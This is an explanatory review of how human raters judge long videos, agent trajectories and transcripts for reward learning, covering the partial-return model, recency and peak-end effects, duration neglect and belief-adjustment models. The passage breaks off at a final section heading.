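# Eliciting human judgments of long videos, agent trajectories and transcripts for reward learning

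## What does reward learning ask of a human rater, and why does length matter?

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, so in reward learning people say which samples of behaviour they prefer. A second model learns to predict their answers, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers have trained chatbots, simulated robots and image generators this way, mostly under the name reinforcement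 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The samples used to be short, but they now include videos that last minutes, conversations of many turns, and records of software agents that take hundreds of steps. A person who judges one of these must take in a lot before giving a verdict, and it is unclear whether the verdict still means what it is assumed to mean in training. Television engineers met a similar problem decades ago, when they asked people to rate programmes whose picture quality kept changing.

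### From a judgment to a reward

A rater is a person who judges material from a trajectory, a video or a transcript. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did from start to finish. A transcript is the written record of a conversation or of an agent's messages and actions. A segment is a continuous piece of a trajectory or video that the rater judges by itself.

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues is still the usual template. Three processes run at the same time:

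1. The policy, meaning the part of the system that chooses actions, produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards actions with a higher predicted reward.
2. Software cuts pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows each pair to a rater, who picks the better one, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model, a neural network that gives every step a score, to all the comparisons collected so far.

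Raters must keep giving new judgments as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

Raters could instead score each segment. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently, especially on the robot tasks. However, each comparison carries little information, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Either way, the rater judges each segment as a whole. A single score given after a sequence ends is an overall rating, and a comparison implicitly involves two of these. With a continuous rating, the rater updates the judgment throughout the sequence, usually with a slider. Continuous ratings are uncommon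 in reward learning, though Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related method, reward sketching, in which the rater draws a curve of the reward over time while watching the recording.

### Adding up the moments

The rater gives one answer about a whole segment, but the reward model has to score every step in it. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with this formula:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

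Here σ¹ and σ² are the two segments, ≻ means "preferred to", and P̂ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers σ¹. At step *t* of a segment, the agent observes *o* and takes action *a*, and r̂ is the reward model's score for that step. Σ adds these scores over all the steps, and exp raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the total, which keeps every term positive. The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

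A reward model might score the three steps of clip 1 at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the three steps of clip 2 at 1, 1 and −1.5. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers clip 1 is *e*^1.5 / (*e*^1.5 + *e*^0.5), which is about 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the rater picks clip 2. Training adjusts the step scores to reduce this penalty across the whole set of comparisons.

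If the bad moment in clip 2 comes at the beginning instead of the end, the clip's total is still 0.5 and the predicted chance of choosing clip 1 is still 73%. But if the rater looked away during the bad moment, or has forgotten it by the time of the verdict, clip 2 adds up to 2 for that rater, and the chance of choosing clip 1 falls to 38%.

So the formula describes a rater who notices every moment, remembers it until the verdict, and gives every moment equal weight. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the unweighted sum of rewards in a segment its partial return, and the assumption that raters compare segments by this sum the partial-return model. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that the formula treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a segment, and that weighting times differently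 would also have been reasonable. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% above to 71%. This accounts for random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but not for a bad moment that most raters overlook because it came early.

The assumption is still common. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained robot arms with the same formula, and *SP3O* (2026) reports that most work in the field uses the partial-return model, though it departs from that model itself. The best-known alternative is the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which a rater compares how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Equal weighting is also a choice. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) writes the total for a segment as a weighted sum, sets every weight to 1 for an ideal simulated rater, and gives a noisy simulated rater unequal, "myopic"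 weights.

Simulated raters are probably one reason the assumption has caused so little trouble. In their simulated tasks, Ni and colleagues replaced the human with a script that always picks the segment with the higher reward, a common practice in this research. Such a script has no lapses of attention or memory. An experiment that relies on it can show that a method learns efficiently, but it can't show what happens when a person watches something long.

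### Why a second or two was enough in 2017

Christiano and colleagues showed raters 1.5-second clips of the simulated robots and 1.7-second clips of the Atari games. They chose these lengths based on how long raters took to judge them. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, the time per judgment grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. They tried to use the shortest clip for which this held. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so there was little to gain from using them.

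Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per comparison. Training on 700 comparisons, which take under an hour at that pace, nearly matched training on the true reward across the robot tasks. Earlier researchers had asked for preferences over whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as they had, with less than ten times the human effort.

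Short clips also made it easy to rate in the way the formula assumes, since almost nobody forgets the start of a 1.5-second clip. The researchers narrowed the task further by asking raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and, on the Atari games, to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. Even so, raters needed help with one of the three demands, because the researchers had to tell them how to combine moments less than two seconds apart. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, the instructions specified that being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This rule fits a sum of rewards, provided that the penalty grows faster than the distance. On one game, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of it are confusing.

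### Faults that no short clip shows

Many of the faults that matter in current systems lie in the relation between moments that are far apart.

Video generators typically make clips of 5 to 10 seconds, according to *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026), and developers now extend them to minutes by generating each new stretch from the ones before it. Small errors then feed into later frames, and the video drifts. *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists the symptoms: falling picture quality, characters or objects that change identity, motion that stalls, and frames that freeze. With one generator, *StableWorld* (2026) found that small differences between frames built up into severe degradation when the video stayed within one scene, but that the picture rarely collapsed when the scene changed often. A rater who saw only two seconds from the middle of a drifting video might find nothing wrong.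 One who saw only the last two seconds would notice the poor picture but couldn't know that it had once been sharp, or that a character's face had changed. The usual way of measuring drift is to compare segments from across the video. *Speculative Forcing for Efficient Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) scores the image quality of fifteen two-second segments of a 30-second video by machine and reports how widely the scores spread.

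An agent's early mistake can be harder still to see. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent carried on as though the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. A rater shown only steps 7 to 22 would see an agent competently writing web pages. *FALAT* (2026) makes the general point that the steps after an early mistake can each look reasonable while carrying the mistake forward.

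That run was an extreme case of a common pattern. In 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps, Zhao and colleagues placed the decisive error at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. The runs came from models that are no longer current, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures may have changed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found something similar in 95 failed runs of quite different systems, annotated by an AI model. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the symptom was 67% of the run. In one trajectory they discuss, an agent sent its question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

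In conversation, the equivalent fault is a contradiction. In an example from *MultiChallenge* (2025), a model helps a user set up an e-reader and explains that the next step after connecting to wifi is to register the device. In the final turn, the user asks whether, now that the wifi works, the only thing left is to choose a book. Most leading models of the time said yes, contradicting the earlier instruction. A rater who read only that answer would find it friendly and plausible, and would have no reason to mark it down.

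Raters can see such faults when they are shown the whole sequence, but judging it takes longer. If a rater watches two 30-second videos one after the other, each comparison takes at least a minute, so the 700 comparisons that once took under an hour would take almost twelve. The answers are also harder to learn from, because a single judgment of a long sequence doesn't show which moment led to it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that shorter segments avoid it. Its experiments still use whole trajectories, partly because summed rewards over short segments predict people's choices poorly.

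### Combining, remembering and paying attention

Length makes the rater's job harder in three ways, which call for different remedies.

Even a rater who has seen and remembered everything still has to turn a sharp first minute and a blurred second minute into one verdict, and people don't obviously do this by adding. They may give extra weight to the last part, which is called the recency effect. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the beginning and end of a video might sway preferences disproportionately, though they base this on research about recommender systems. In the website run, a plain sum gives the right answer only if the score for one silent failure at step 2 outweighs the scores for some twenty steps of tidy work. A rater who knows how the run ended might well weigh the failure that heavily, but one who is impressed by the tidy work might not.

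Memory is a separate problem, because raters can only weigh a moment if they remember it when they give their verdict. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing AI judges, specifies contradictions in which "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors" some turns later. To catch one, the reader must remember the earlier claim or go back for it. Raters can reread transcripts and replay videos, but they mostly do so when they already suspect something. A slider helps with faults like blur, which raters can score while it is on screen. It helps much less with a changed face or a contradicted instruction, where neither moment is bad by itself. Those faults also fit the formula poorly, because the right score for the later moment depends on the earlier one. A reward model that takes in the whole sequence, as some newer ones surveyed by Kaufmann and colleagues do,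 can allow for this, but only if the rater caught the fault.

Raters can miss evidence even while it is on screen, because their attention fails. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on tasks in which people watch for brief, infrequent signals. That research began with the finding that people detect fewer targets the longer they have been at the task. According to the research summary in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes sooner when the task is harder. These figures may not apply to judging a video, which isn't the same as watching for a signal. Looking for one failed command in a long transcript seems closer. Klein and Feltmate describe two explanations for the missed targets. People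 may become worse at telling a target from a non-target, or they may start to require stronger evidence before they report one. Similarly, a tired rater might not see the failed command, or might see it and not report it.

Raters of short clips get tired too, and those in 2017 compared hundreds or thousands of pairs. But a lapse in attention spoiled only a comparison or two, regardless of the clips' content. In a 40-minute recording, a lapse is more likely to fall in the second half, so the reward model would learn from raters who regularly saw less of the ending.

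## How do people turn changing quality into one overall rating?

Digital television gave engineers a practical reason to study how people rate changing quality. Broadcasters compressed programmes using the MPEG-2 standard, often at a fixed data rate, so a quiet landscape could look perfect while a football match a minute later broke up into visible blocks. To give the whole programme one score, engineers had to know how raters combine the good and bad stretches. Psychologists were asking much the same question about pain and pleasure. Both groups found that raters give extra weight to the end and the worst moments, and little weight to how long things last. However, a plain average also predicts overall ratings surprisingly well, and some raters and situations don't follow the pattern.

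### Late faults cost more

The cleanest test is to move one fault to a different point in a clip and change nothing else. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) did this in *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, using MPEG-2 clips at data rates from 1 to 7.5 megabits per second. They used 30-second clips as well as the usual 10-second ones to show raters a more realistic range of quality. Raters scored each compressed clip and its undamaged original. Ratings of a 30-second clip were typically about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the same fault fell in the last 10 seconds instead of the first 10.

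A plain sum or average can't produce that gap, so the raters showed a recency effect. Aldridge and colleagues thought the short span of working memory (9 to 15 seconds by one estimate) was probably responsible. Hands, a member of the team, and Avons later studied when the effect disappears.

Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, fitted a formula that predicts overall ratings from continuous ones. Their raters gave continuous ratings of a three-minute MPEG-2 video and overall ratings of segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds from the same material. In the formula, the weight of a moment fades exponentially with its distance from the end, and strong faults count disproportionately. The best fit had a decay constant of 26 seconds and a power of 3 for the strong faults.

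The fading part is a weighted average. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment*, give a version that counts in frames. In seconds, it becomes:

$$Q = \sum_{t} w_t\, q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-(T-t)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-(T-k)/\tau}}$$

Here *Q* is the overall rating, *q* is the quality at time *t*, *T* is the length of the clip, and τ is the decay constant. The denominator sums the numerator over the whole clip so that the weights *w* add up to 1. If τ is 26 seconds, a moment's weight halves with every 18 seconds that pass before the rating.

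The share of the weight that falls on the last *a* seconds is then

$$\frac{1-e^{-a/\tau}}{1-e^{-T/\tau}}$$

The last 10 seconds of a 30-second clip carry (1 − 0.681) / (1 − 0.315), or about 47%, of the weight. The middle 10 seconds carry about 32% and the first 10 about 22%, whereas equal weighting would give each a third. In a 180-second clip, the last minute carries 90% of the weight. The last 10 seconds carry about 32% and the first 10 under 0.1%, whereas equal weighting would give each of these 10-second segments 5.6%.

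The formula roughly agrees with the earlier experiment. Suppose a fault lowers the quality by two points for 10 seconds of a 30-second clip. According to the formula, the overall rating would drop by 0.93 points if the fault came at the end and by 0.43 if it came at the start, a difference of half a point. This is a loose check, because the difference grows with the severity of the fault.

These percentages are extrapolated from one fit to one three-minute video, and there is little reason to trust them for much longer material. In a ten-minute video, the same constant would give the first minute less than a billionth of the weight. It's hard to believe that raters would so completely ignore a minute of unwatchable picture nine minutes later. The constant may also depend on the kind of fault. Raters of compressed television judged blocks and blur, which they could see at once, so their constant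 may not suit a story that stops making sense.

### Bad moments count for more than their length

The power of 3 in Hamberg and de Ridder's model produces a peak effect, meaning that the most intense moment, often the worst, has extra weight in the overall rating. A standard way to build this in is the Minkowski mean, which raises every value to a power, averages the results, and then undoes the power. Let *d* be the impairment at time *t*, in points below perfect quality. The overall impairment *D* is then:

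$$D = \left(\sum_t w_t\, d_t^{\,3}\right)^{1/3}$$

Two 30-second clips show the effect of the cube if we ignore recency and give every second the same weight. One clip is a point below perfect throughout. The other is perfect for 20 seconds and three points below perfect for 10. Both have an average impairment of 1. With the cube, the first clip still scores 1, but the second scores the cube root of 27/3, or about 2.1, so the rater would judge it to be about twice as bad.

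The same arithmetic gives little weight to how long a fault lasts. If the deep fault lasts 20 seconds instead of 10, its score rises only from 2.1 to 2.6. In an otherwise perfect clip, a fault does twice the damage if it is twice as deep or lasts eight times as long.

The cube also softens the recency effect, so the percentages above exaggerate how much a fault's position matters. With the recency weights included, a three-point fault that lasts 10 seconds gives an overall impairment of 2.3 if it comes at the end of a 30-second clip and 1.8 if it comes at the start. The difference is again about half a point, although the late fault has more than twice the weight. In a 180-second clip, a four-point fault in the first 10 seconds would still give an overall impairment of 0.3 despite its tiny share of the weight, compared with 2.7 for the same fault in the last 10 seconds.

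Hamberg and de Ridder concluded that raters rely mostly on the worst events in a sequence. Aldridge, Hands and colleagues (1998), in *Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, reached a similar conclusion using 24-minute sequences, shown with and without sound. They used single stimulus continuous quality evaluation (SSCQE), the standard slider method for long video, and asked for an overall rating at the end. The lowest points of the slider curve had a disproportionate effect on the overall rating, while their duration had relatively little effect.

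This is another reason to doubt the 26-second constant for long material. If raters had forgotten nearly everything before the last minute or two, bad moments in the other 22 minutes could hardly have influenced them. Unless the worst moments happened to come near the end, raters seem to have remembered them better than steady forgetting would allow.

### Duration neglect

The most detailed evidence about length comes from two experiments on feelings. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes two ways people might judge an episode. They might add up how they felt at every moment, so that each extra unpleasant moment would make the rating worse. Or they might recall a few snapshots and average them, in which case length would not affect the rating. The partial-return model from reward learning is a version of the first.

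An earlier experiment that they describe shows how the predictions differ. People read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, then judged the whole episode. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the peak and the end gives the same order (6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter), while the sum reverses it (19 and 15). Across all the series in that experiment, the peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and length for only 3% more.

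The plain average also gives the right order here, but barely (4.75 against 5). It also gives the right order in a well-known cold-water experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman mention. People held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in it for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more, while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. This is strong evidence against a sum of discomfort, but not against an average, because the milder ending lowers the average.

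In their first study, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students six pleasant short films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. They chose films without a plot, whose content hardly changed, and cut each from about a minute and a half to about half a minute to make a short version. Each student saw either the short or the full version of every film. Students moved a slider throughout each film to show how pleasant or unpleasant it felt, and afterwards marked their total pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

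Tripling the length of the pleasant films did not reliably change their overall ratings. Two of them, a puppy playing and waves on a beach, received lower ratings in the long version, but with 16 students per version, those differences could be chance. The unpleasant films were rated worse when they were longer, with the average going from 55 to 65 on the line. But the students' moment-to-moment slider ratings also worsened as those films went on. After Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the peak and the last 10 seconds, length had almost no correlation with the overall ratings (0.06 for the pleasant films and −0.02 for the unpleasant ones).

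They call this duration neglect, and define it as "little or no independent effect of duration" on the overall judgment. The students did notice the difference in length, and on average estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

A second study, with 96 students, tested whether memory makes the neglect worse. Students ranked the films at the end of the session, and half had known from the start that they would. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among students who knew in advance and 0.12 among those who didn't. The difference fits the idea that length fades from memory faster than images do, but it was only marginally significant.

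The results are less clear on whether the peak and the end both matter. For the pleasant films, each helped predict the overall rating after controlling for the other, but for the unpleasant films, the peak helped and the end added almost nothing. This may be because the unpleasant films mostly got worse as they went on, so the worst moment and the last moment were nearly the same. A film that starts badly and then improves would separate their effects much better.

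Whether duration neglect is a mistake depends on what is being rated. Twice as much pain is worse, so a rater who ignores the length of a painful episode has missed something. A two-hour film does not have twice the picture quality of a one-hour film, so an average is a sensible thing to report. But raters should take into account the share of the time that was bad. A programme that is blurred for 10 of its 24 minutes is clearly worse than one blurred for 20 seconds, and the finding of Aldridge and colleagues with 24-minute sequences suggests that raters mark down the first by less than they should.

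Studies of online streaming show that the neglect is only partial. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (Duanmu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports overall ratings by 97 raters of 1,350 streamed videos, which averaged about 31 seconds. Some of the videos stalled while the player waited for data. Ratings fell as the stalls got longer, but the decline began to slow at around two seconds. It sped up again at around six seconds, which the researchers took to mean that raters had lost patience. So raters may score videos with three-second and five-second stalls similarly, but score one with a ten-second stall much lower.

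### Quick to mark down, slow to forgive

Gros and Chateau (2001), in *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality*, found another asymmetry when they asked people to rate telephone speech continuously while its quality changed. Ratings adjusted faster after a large, sudden drop (a time constant of about 10 seconds) than after a large, sudden improvement (about 30 seconds). In a second experiment, the overall rating depended on when the drop or improvement occurred, and showed a recency effect, as with television.

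In *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011) found the same asymmetry on a much shorter timescale. They call it hysteresis, meaning that a rater's score drops sharply when quality falls and stays low for a while after quality recovers. Their 38 raters watched 150 damaged versions of ten video clips, each 8 to 10 seconds long, moving a slider during each clip and giving an overall rating afterwards.

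Suppose a ten-second clip has a quality of 5 except in the third second, when it falls to 1. A rater who moved the slider instantly in both directions would give an average rating of 4.6. A rater who lowered it instantly but raised it by only one point per second would record 5, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, for an average of 4.0. This lag makes the one bad second lower the average by 1 point instead of 0.4.

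If the bad second comes last instead, the slider has no time to recover and both raters average 4.6. So if the overall rating follows the slider's average, hysteresis means an early fault lowers the rating more than a late one. The recency effect works in the opposite direction, so the two might partly cancel in a short clip, although none of these studies has tested this.

Seshadrinathan and Bovik built hysteresis into software that predicts video ratings by adding it to existing programs that score pictures automatically. At each moment, their rule takes the worst score from the previous two seconds and combines it with the scores for the next two seconds, giving extra weight to the worst of these. It then averages the results over the whole clip. The rule improved agreement with the raters' overall ratings for every program they tried. For the best program, the rank correlation rose from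 0.79 to 0.84. However, both parts of the rule stress bad moments, so the improvement could come from a peak effect as much as from slow recovery. *Priorformer* (2024) predicts the quality of amateur videos with a neural network and still uses a version of the rule to combine the frames.

### How far a plain average gets

Seshadrinathan and Bovik's ratings also give one of the best arguments for simple averaging. After they left out the first second, when raters were still reacting, the average slider position had a correlation of 0.96 with the overall rating. Schemes that gave extra weight to later parts of the clip did worse. Seshadrinathan and Bovik suggest that their clips were too short for a recency effect and that the timing of the faults varied too much between clips.

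This is consistent with hysteresis, because the slider positions already include the sharp drops and slow recoveries. Averaging them is therefore different from averaging the picture quality, and a researcher who has only measurements of the picture still needs to account for how raters react to it.

Research outside television suggests something similar. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of how people look back on experiences. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with the overall judgment (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This was stronger than the correlations for the beginning, the least intense moment, and whether the experience was getting better or worse. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the overall judgment about as well as the peak and end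 did.

This last result doesn't show that people average, or that they use only the peak and the end, because the two predictions are hard to tell apart in most sets of experiences. If a clip looks consistently good or consistently poor, its average, ending and worst moment will all be similar. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies of daily mood, the average had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with the end and 0.79 to 0.84 with the peak. To find out which one people use, researchers have to measure how much the peak and end add to a prediction based on the average, or design sequences with the same average and different peaks.

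Scharbert and colleagues recorded the moods of 1,889 people in Germany and Poland several times a day for four weeks, collecting about 131,000 reports, and then asked the participants how happy they were. The peak and the end influenced the answers beyond what the average could explain. The strength of this influence depended on the wording of the question and on whether a "peak" meant a single moment or a whole week, with weeks mattering more. Earlier studies had disagreed, and many had fewer than 80 participants, too few to detect a small effect.

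Over a single day, the extra influence seems small. Neubauer et al. (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that people's ratings of a whole day agreed fairly well with the average of their ratings during it. For negative feelings, the day's rating leaned slightly towards the worst and most recent moments. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites surveys in three countries where the duration-weighted average best predicted how people judged a day, and the end of the day hardly counted. The paper suggests that mild, everyday episodes produce weaker effects than ice water or painful medical procedures. If so, a video with moderate compression faults may be closer to an ordinary day than to an amputation film.

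Tu and colleagues compared eleven ways of turning frame scores into one score, plus a combination of several. They tested each on two large collections of amateur videos, each 8 to 10 seconds long, using five programs to score the frames. The recency weighting did no better than the plain average on one collection, and on the other it was slightly worse with all five programs. Its weights faded much faster than those of Hamberg and de Ridder; at 30 frames a second, the decay constant would be a little over three seconds.

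Scoring a clip by only its worst 10% of frames predicted people's ratings better than averaging all the frames did, but only where quality varied. On the collection with more camera movement, it did better with all five programs, though rank correlations rose by only about 0.03 on average. On the steadier collection, it did worse with four of the five. This makes sense because the worst tenth of a clip with steady quality differs little from the rest, so ignoring the other frames only discards information.

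So an average is often good enough for a 10-second clip. For clips of about 30 seconds, the evidence is mixed. In *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2018) collected continuous and overall ratings from 65 people who watched streamed videos about 25 seconds long. The correlation between the continuous and overall ratings was only 0.58 between the fourth and fifth seconds but 0.94 twenty seconds later, which they interpret as a recency effect.

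However, slider readings near the end are also the closest in time to the overall rating, and a slider that recovers slowly still partly reflects earlier moments. The correlation could therefore rise even if raters gave every moment equal weight. The 1995 television experiment is stronger evidence because Aldridge and colleagues changed only the position of the fault.

Researchers are still looking for the best way to summarize moment-by-moment ratings. *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (2026) has people rate 30 seconds of environmental sound continuously and again immediately afterwards, to find which period or summary of the continuous ratings comes closest to the overall judgment. It also cites earlier work in which overall judgments of a soundscape were related to the average, the peak, whether the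 experience was getting better or worse, and the listener's mood while remembering it. No weighting of moments can account for that mood, because it isn't part of the sequence.

### Raters who don't fit the pattern

All of these results are averages over many raters, and individual raters can differ quite a bit. Duanmu and colleagues compared each person's ratings of two sets of videos with similar average quality. In one set the first few seconds were poor, and in the other the last few were. About 60% of raters were influenced mainly by the ending. The rest either were more sensitive to the beginning (a primacy effect) or treated the two about equally.

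A single recency weight would therefore describe a typical rater in that study but be wrong for a large minority. Inattention may explain some of the primacy effect. In a pilot study, Duanmu and colleagues noticed that people gradually lost interest and paid attention only to the first few pieces of each video. For the main experiment, they had raters press a key whenever the video stalled, partly to keep them watching. This probably reduced the problem, but raters could press the key at every stall and still pay less attention to the picture.

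Exceptionally bad moments may also affect the overall rating more than exceptionally good ones. In *Peak-end effects in video Quality of Experience* (2016), people watched a series of videos and then rated the whole series. The end had extra weight whether the last videos had good or bad technical quality, but the peak effect appeared only for bad videos. This fits the cube in Hamberg and de Ridder's model, which magnifies impairments and has no equivalent for unusually good quality.

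Peak effects can also occur without duration neglect. Li and Lapate (2022) showed people sequences that mixed different emotions and changed over time, and found a peak-end effect in the overall ratings but no duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films in which hardly anything changed, and thought that drawing attention to time might overcome duration neglect. Distinct parts in a sequence may make it easier to notice how long each part lasts. If so, results from plotless films may understate how much length matters in a video where things happen.

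The recency effect is less clear over days than over seconds. In *Multi-episodic Perceived Quality of an Audio-on-Demand Service*, Guse, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2020) had 93 people listen to an audiobook in parts of six to eight minutes, twice a day for six days. On some days the sound was so heavily compressed that it was barely acceptable as speech. After the sixth day, people rated the service as a whole on a seven-point scale.

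People whose only bad day was the fourth gave an average rating of 4.1, and those whose only bad day was the sixth gave 3.6. With two bad days, the average was 3.0 when they fell on the fourth and fifth days and 2.5 when they fell on the fifth and sixth. Both differences were half a point in the direction of a recency effect, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.136 and p = 0.087). With only 13 to 18 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a recency effect over days.

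The number of bad days had a clearer effect. People who had no bad days by the third day gave the service 4.7. The final rating was 3.6 after one bad day at the end, 2.5 after two and 2.4 after three. A plain average of these groups' ratings of individual sessions would have been about 4.1, 3.6 and 2.9, so in every case the bad days counted for more than they would in an average. The third bad day made almost no further difference, although the rating could have fallen further, since people in that group rated the bad sessions only 1.2.

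## When does the ending lose its extra weight?

The recency effect can disappear when raters judge a clip while it is still running. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on brief faults in digital television pictures. Ratings of a 30-second clip were lower when the worst stretch came at the end than at the beginning, as Aldridge and colleagues had found. But when raters evaluated the picture continuously, the position of the worst stretch no longer affected their ratings. The length of a fault had little effect on the ratings, and the intensity of the worst fault predicted them best.

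Continuous rating probably doesn't remove the peak effect, which also appeared among the slider users in the 24-minute study by Aldridge, Hands and colleagues. It doesn't always remove the recency effect either. Fredrickson and Kahneman's students also used sliders, and the endings of the pleasant films still helped predict their overall ratings. But those students were reporting their feelings, which may work differently from judging a picture.

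The result also casts doubt on Seshadrinathan and Bovik's explanation that their clips were too short for a recency effect. Their raters were moving sliders, which alone might explain why they found no such effect.

### How an opinion changes item by item

Hands and Avons interpreted their results using the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992 to explain why the order of evidence affects people's conclusions. In this model, a person starts with an opinion and adjusts it for each new item:

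$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here *S* is the opinion after item *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s(x)* is the person's assessment of the item. *R* is the reference point the person judges the item against, and the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the opinion moves.

The reference point, *R*, depends on the task. If each item counts for or against something, *R* is 0 and the assessments run from −1 to 1. The weight is then proportional to *S* for a bad item and to 1 − *S* for a good one, so the higher the opinion, the more a bad item lowers it and the less a good item raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise effect.

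Suppose a rater begins undecided, at 0.5, about whether a programme is well made. One scene counts as +0.5 and another as −0.5. The rater is fully sensitive to both, so the good scene is weighted by 1 − *S* and the bad scene by *S*, where *S* is the rater's current opinion. If the good scene comes first, the opinion rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the bad scene comes first, the opinion falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The same two scenes therefore leave the rater with a favourable opinion only if the good one comes last.

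Two good scenes would lead to the same final opinion in either order. Each leaves a fixed fraction of the gap between the current opinion and 1, and multiplying those fractions gives the same result whichever comes first. With scenes of +0.2 and +0.6, the rater ends at 0.84 both ways. So the model predicts order effects only when the evidence mixes good and bad scenes.

When the rater is trying to estimate a level, such as the general quality of a picture, the reference point is their current opinion. The equation then becomes a running average, in which the rater moves the estimate part of the way towards each new moment. If the weight is constant, this produces the same exponential fading as Hamberg and de Ridder's formula. A rater who moved their estimate 3.8% of the way towards the current picture every second would reproduce the 26-second constant, even with a perfect memory of the first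 minute. Hamberg and de Ridder meant the fading weights to simulate better recall of recent material, but a good fit can't show whether raters forgot the beginning or just gave it less weight as they updated their estimate.

The model's predictions also depend on when people answer. If they state a new opinion after every item in a short series, the model predicts recency, as in the example. If they answer once at the end of a short, simple series, it predicts primacy, because the earliest items set the starting point for the rest. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* treats primacy as a well-known effect in final judgments, citing studies in which people thought better of someone when they learned of the good traits before the bad ones.

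Hogarth and Einhorn expected people doing a complex task to update their opinions as they went along, because holding everything back for one final calculation is too much work. People would therefore show recency even if they answered only at the end. According to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000), in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, complexity depends on how familiar the task is and how much information it involves. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected a long series to add a pull towards primacy in both response modes, because people respond less to new items as the items accumulate.

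### Does the model explain the slider result?

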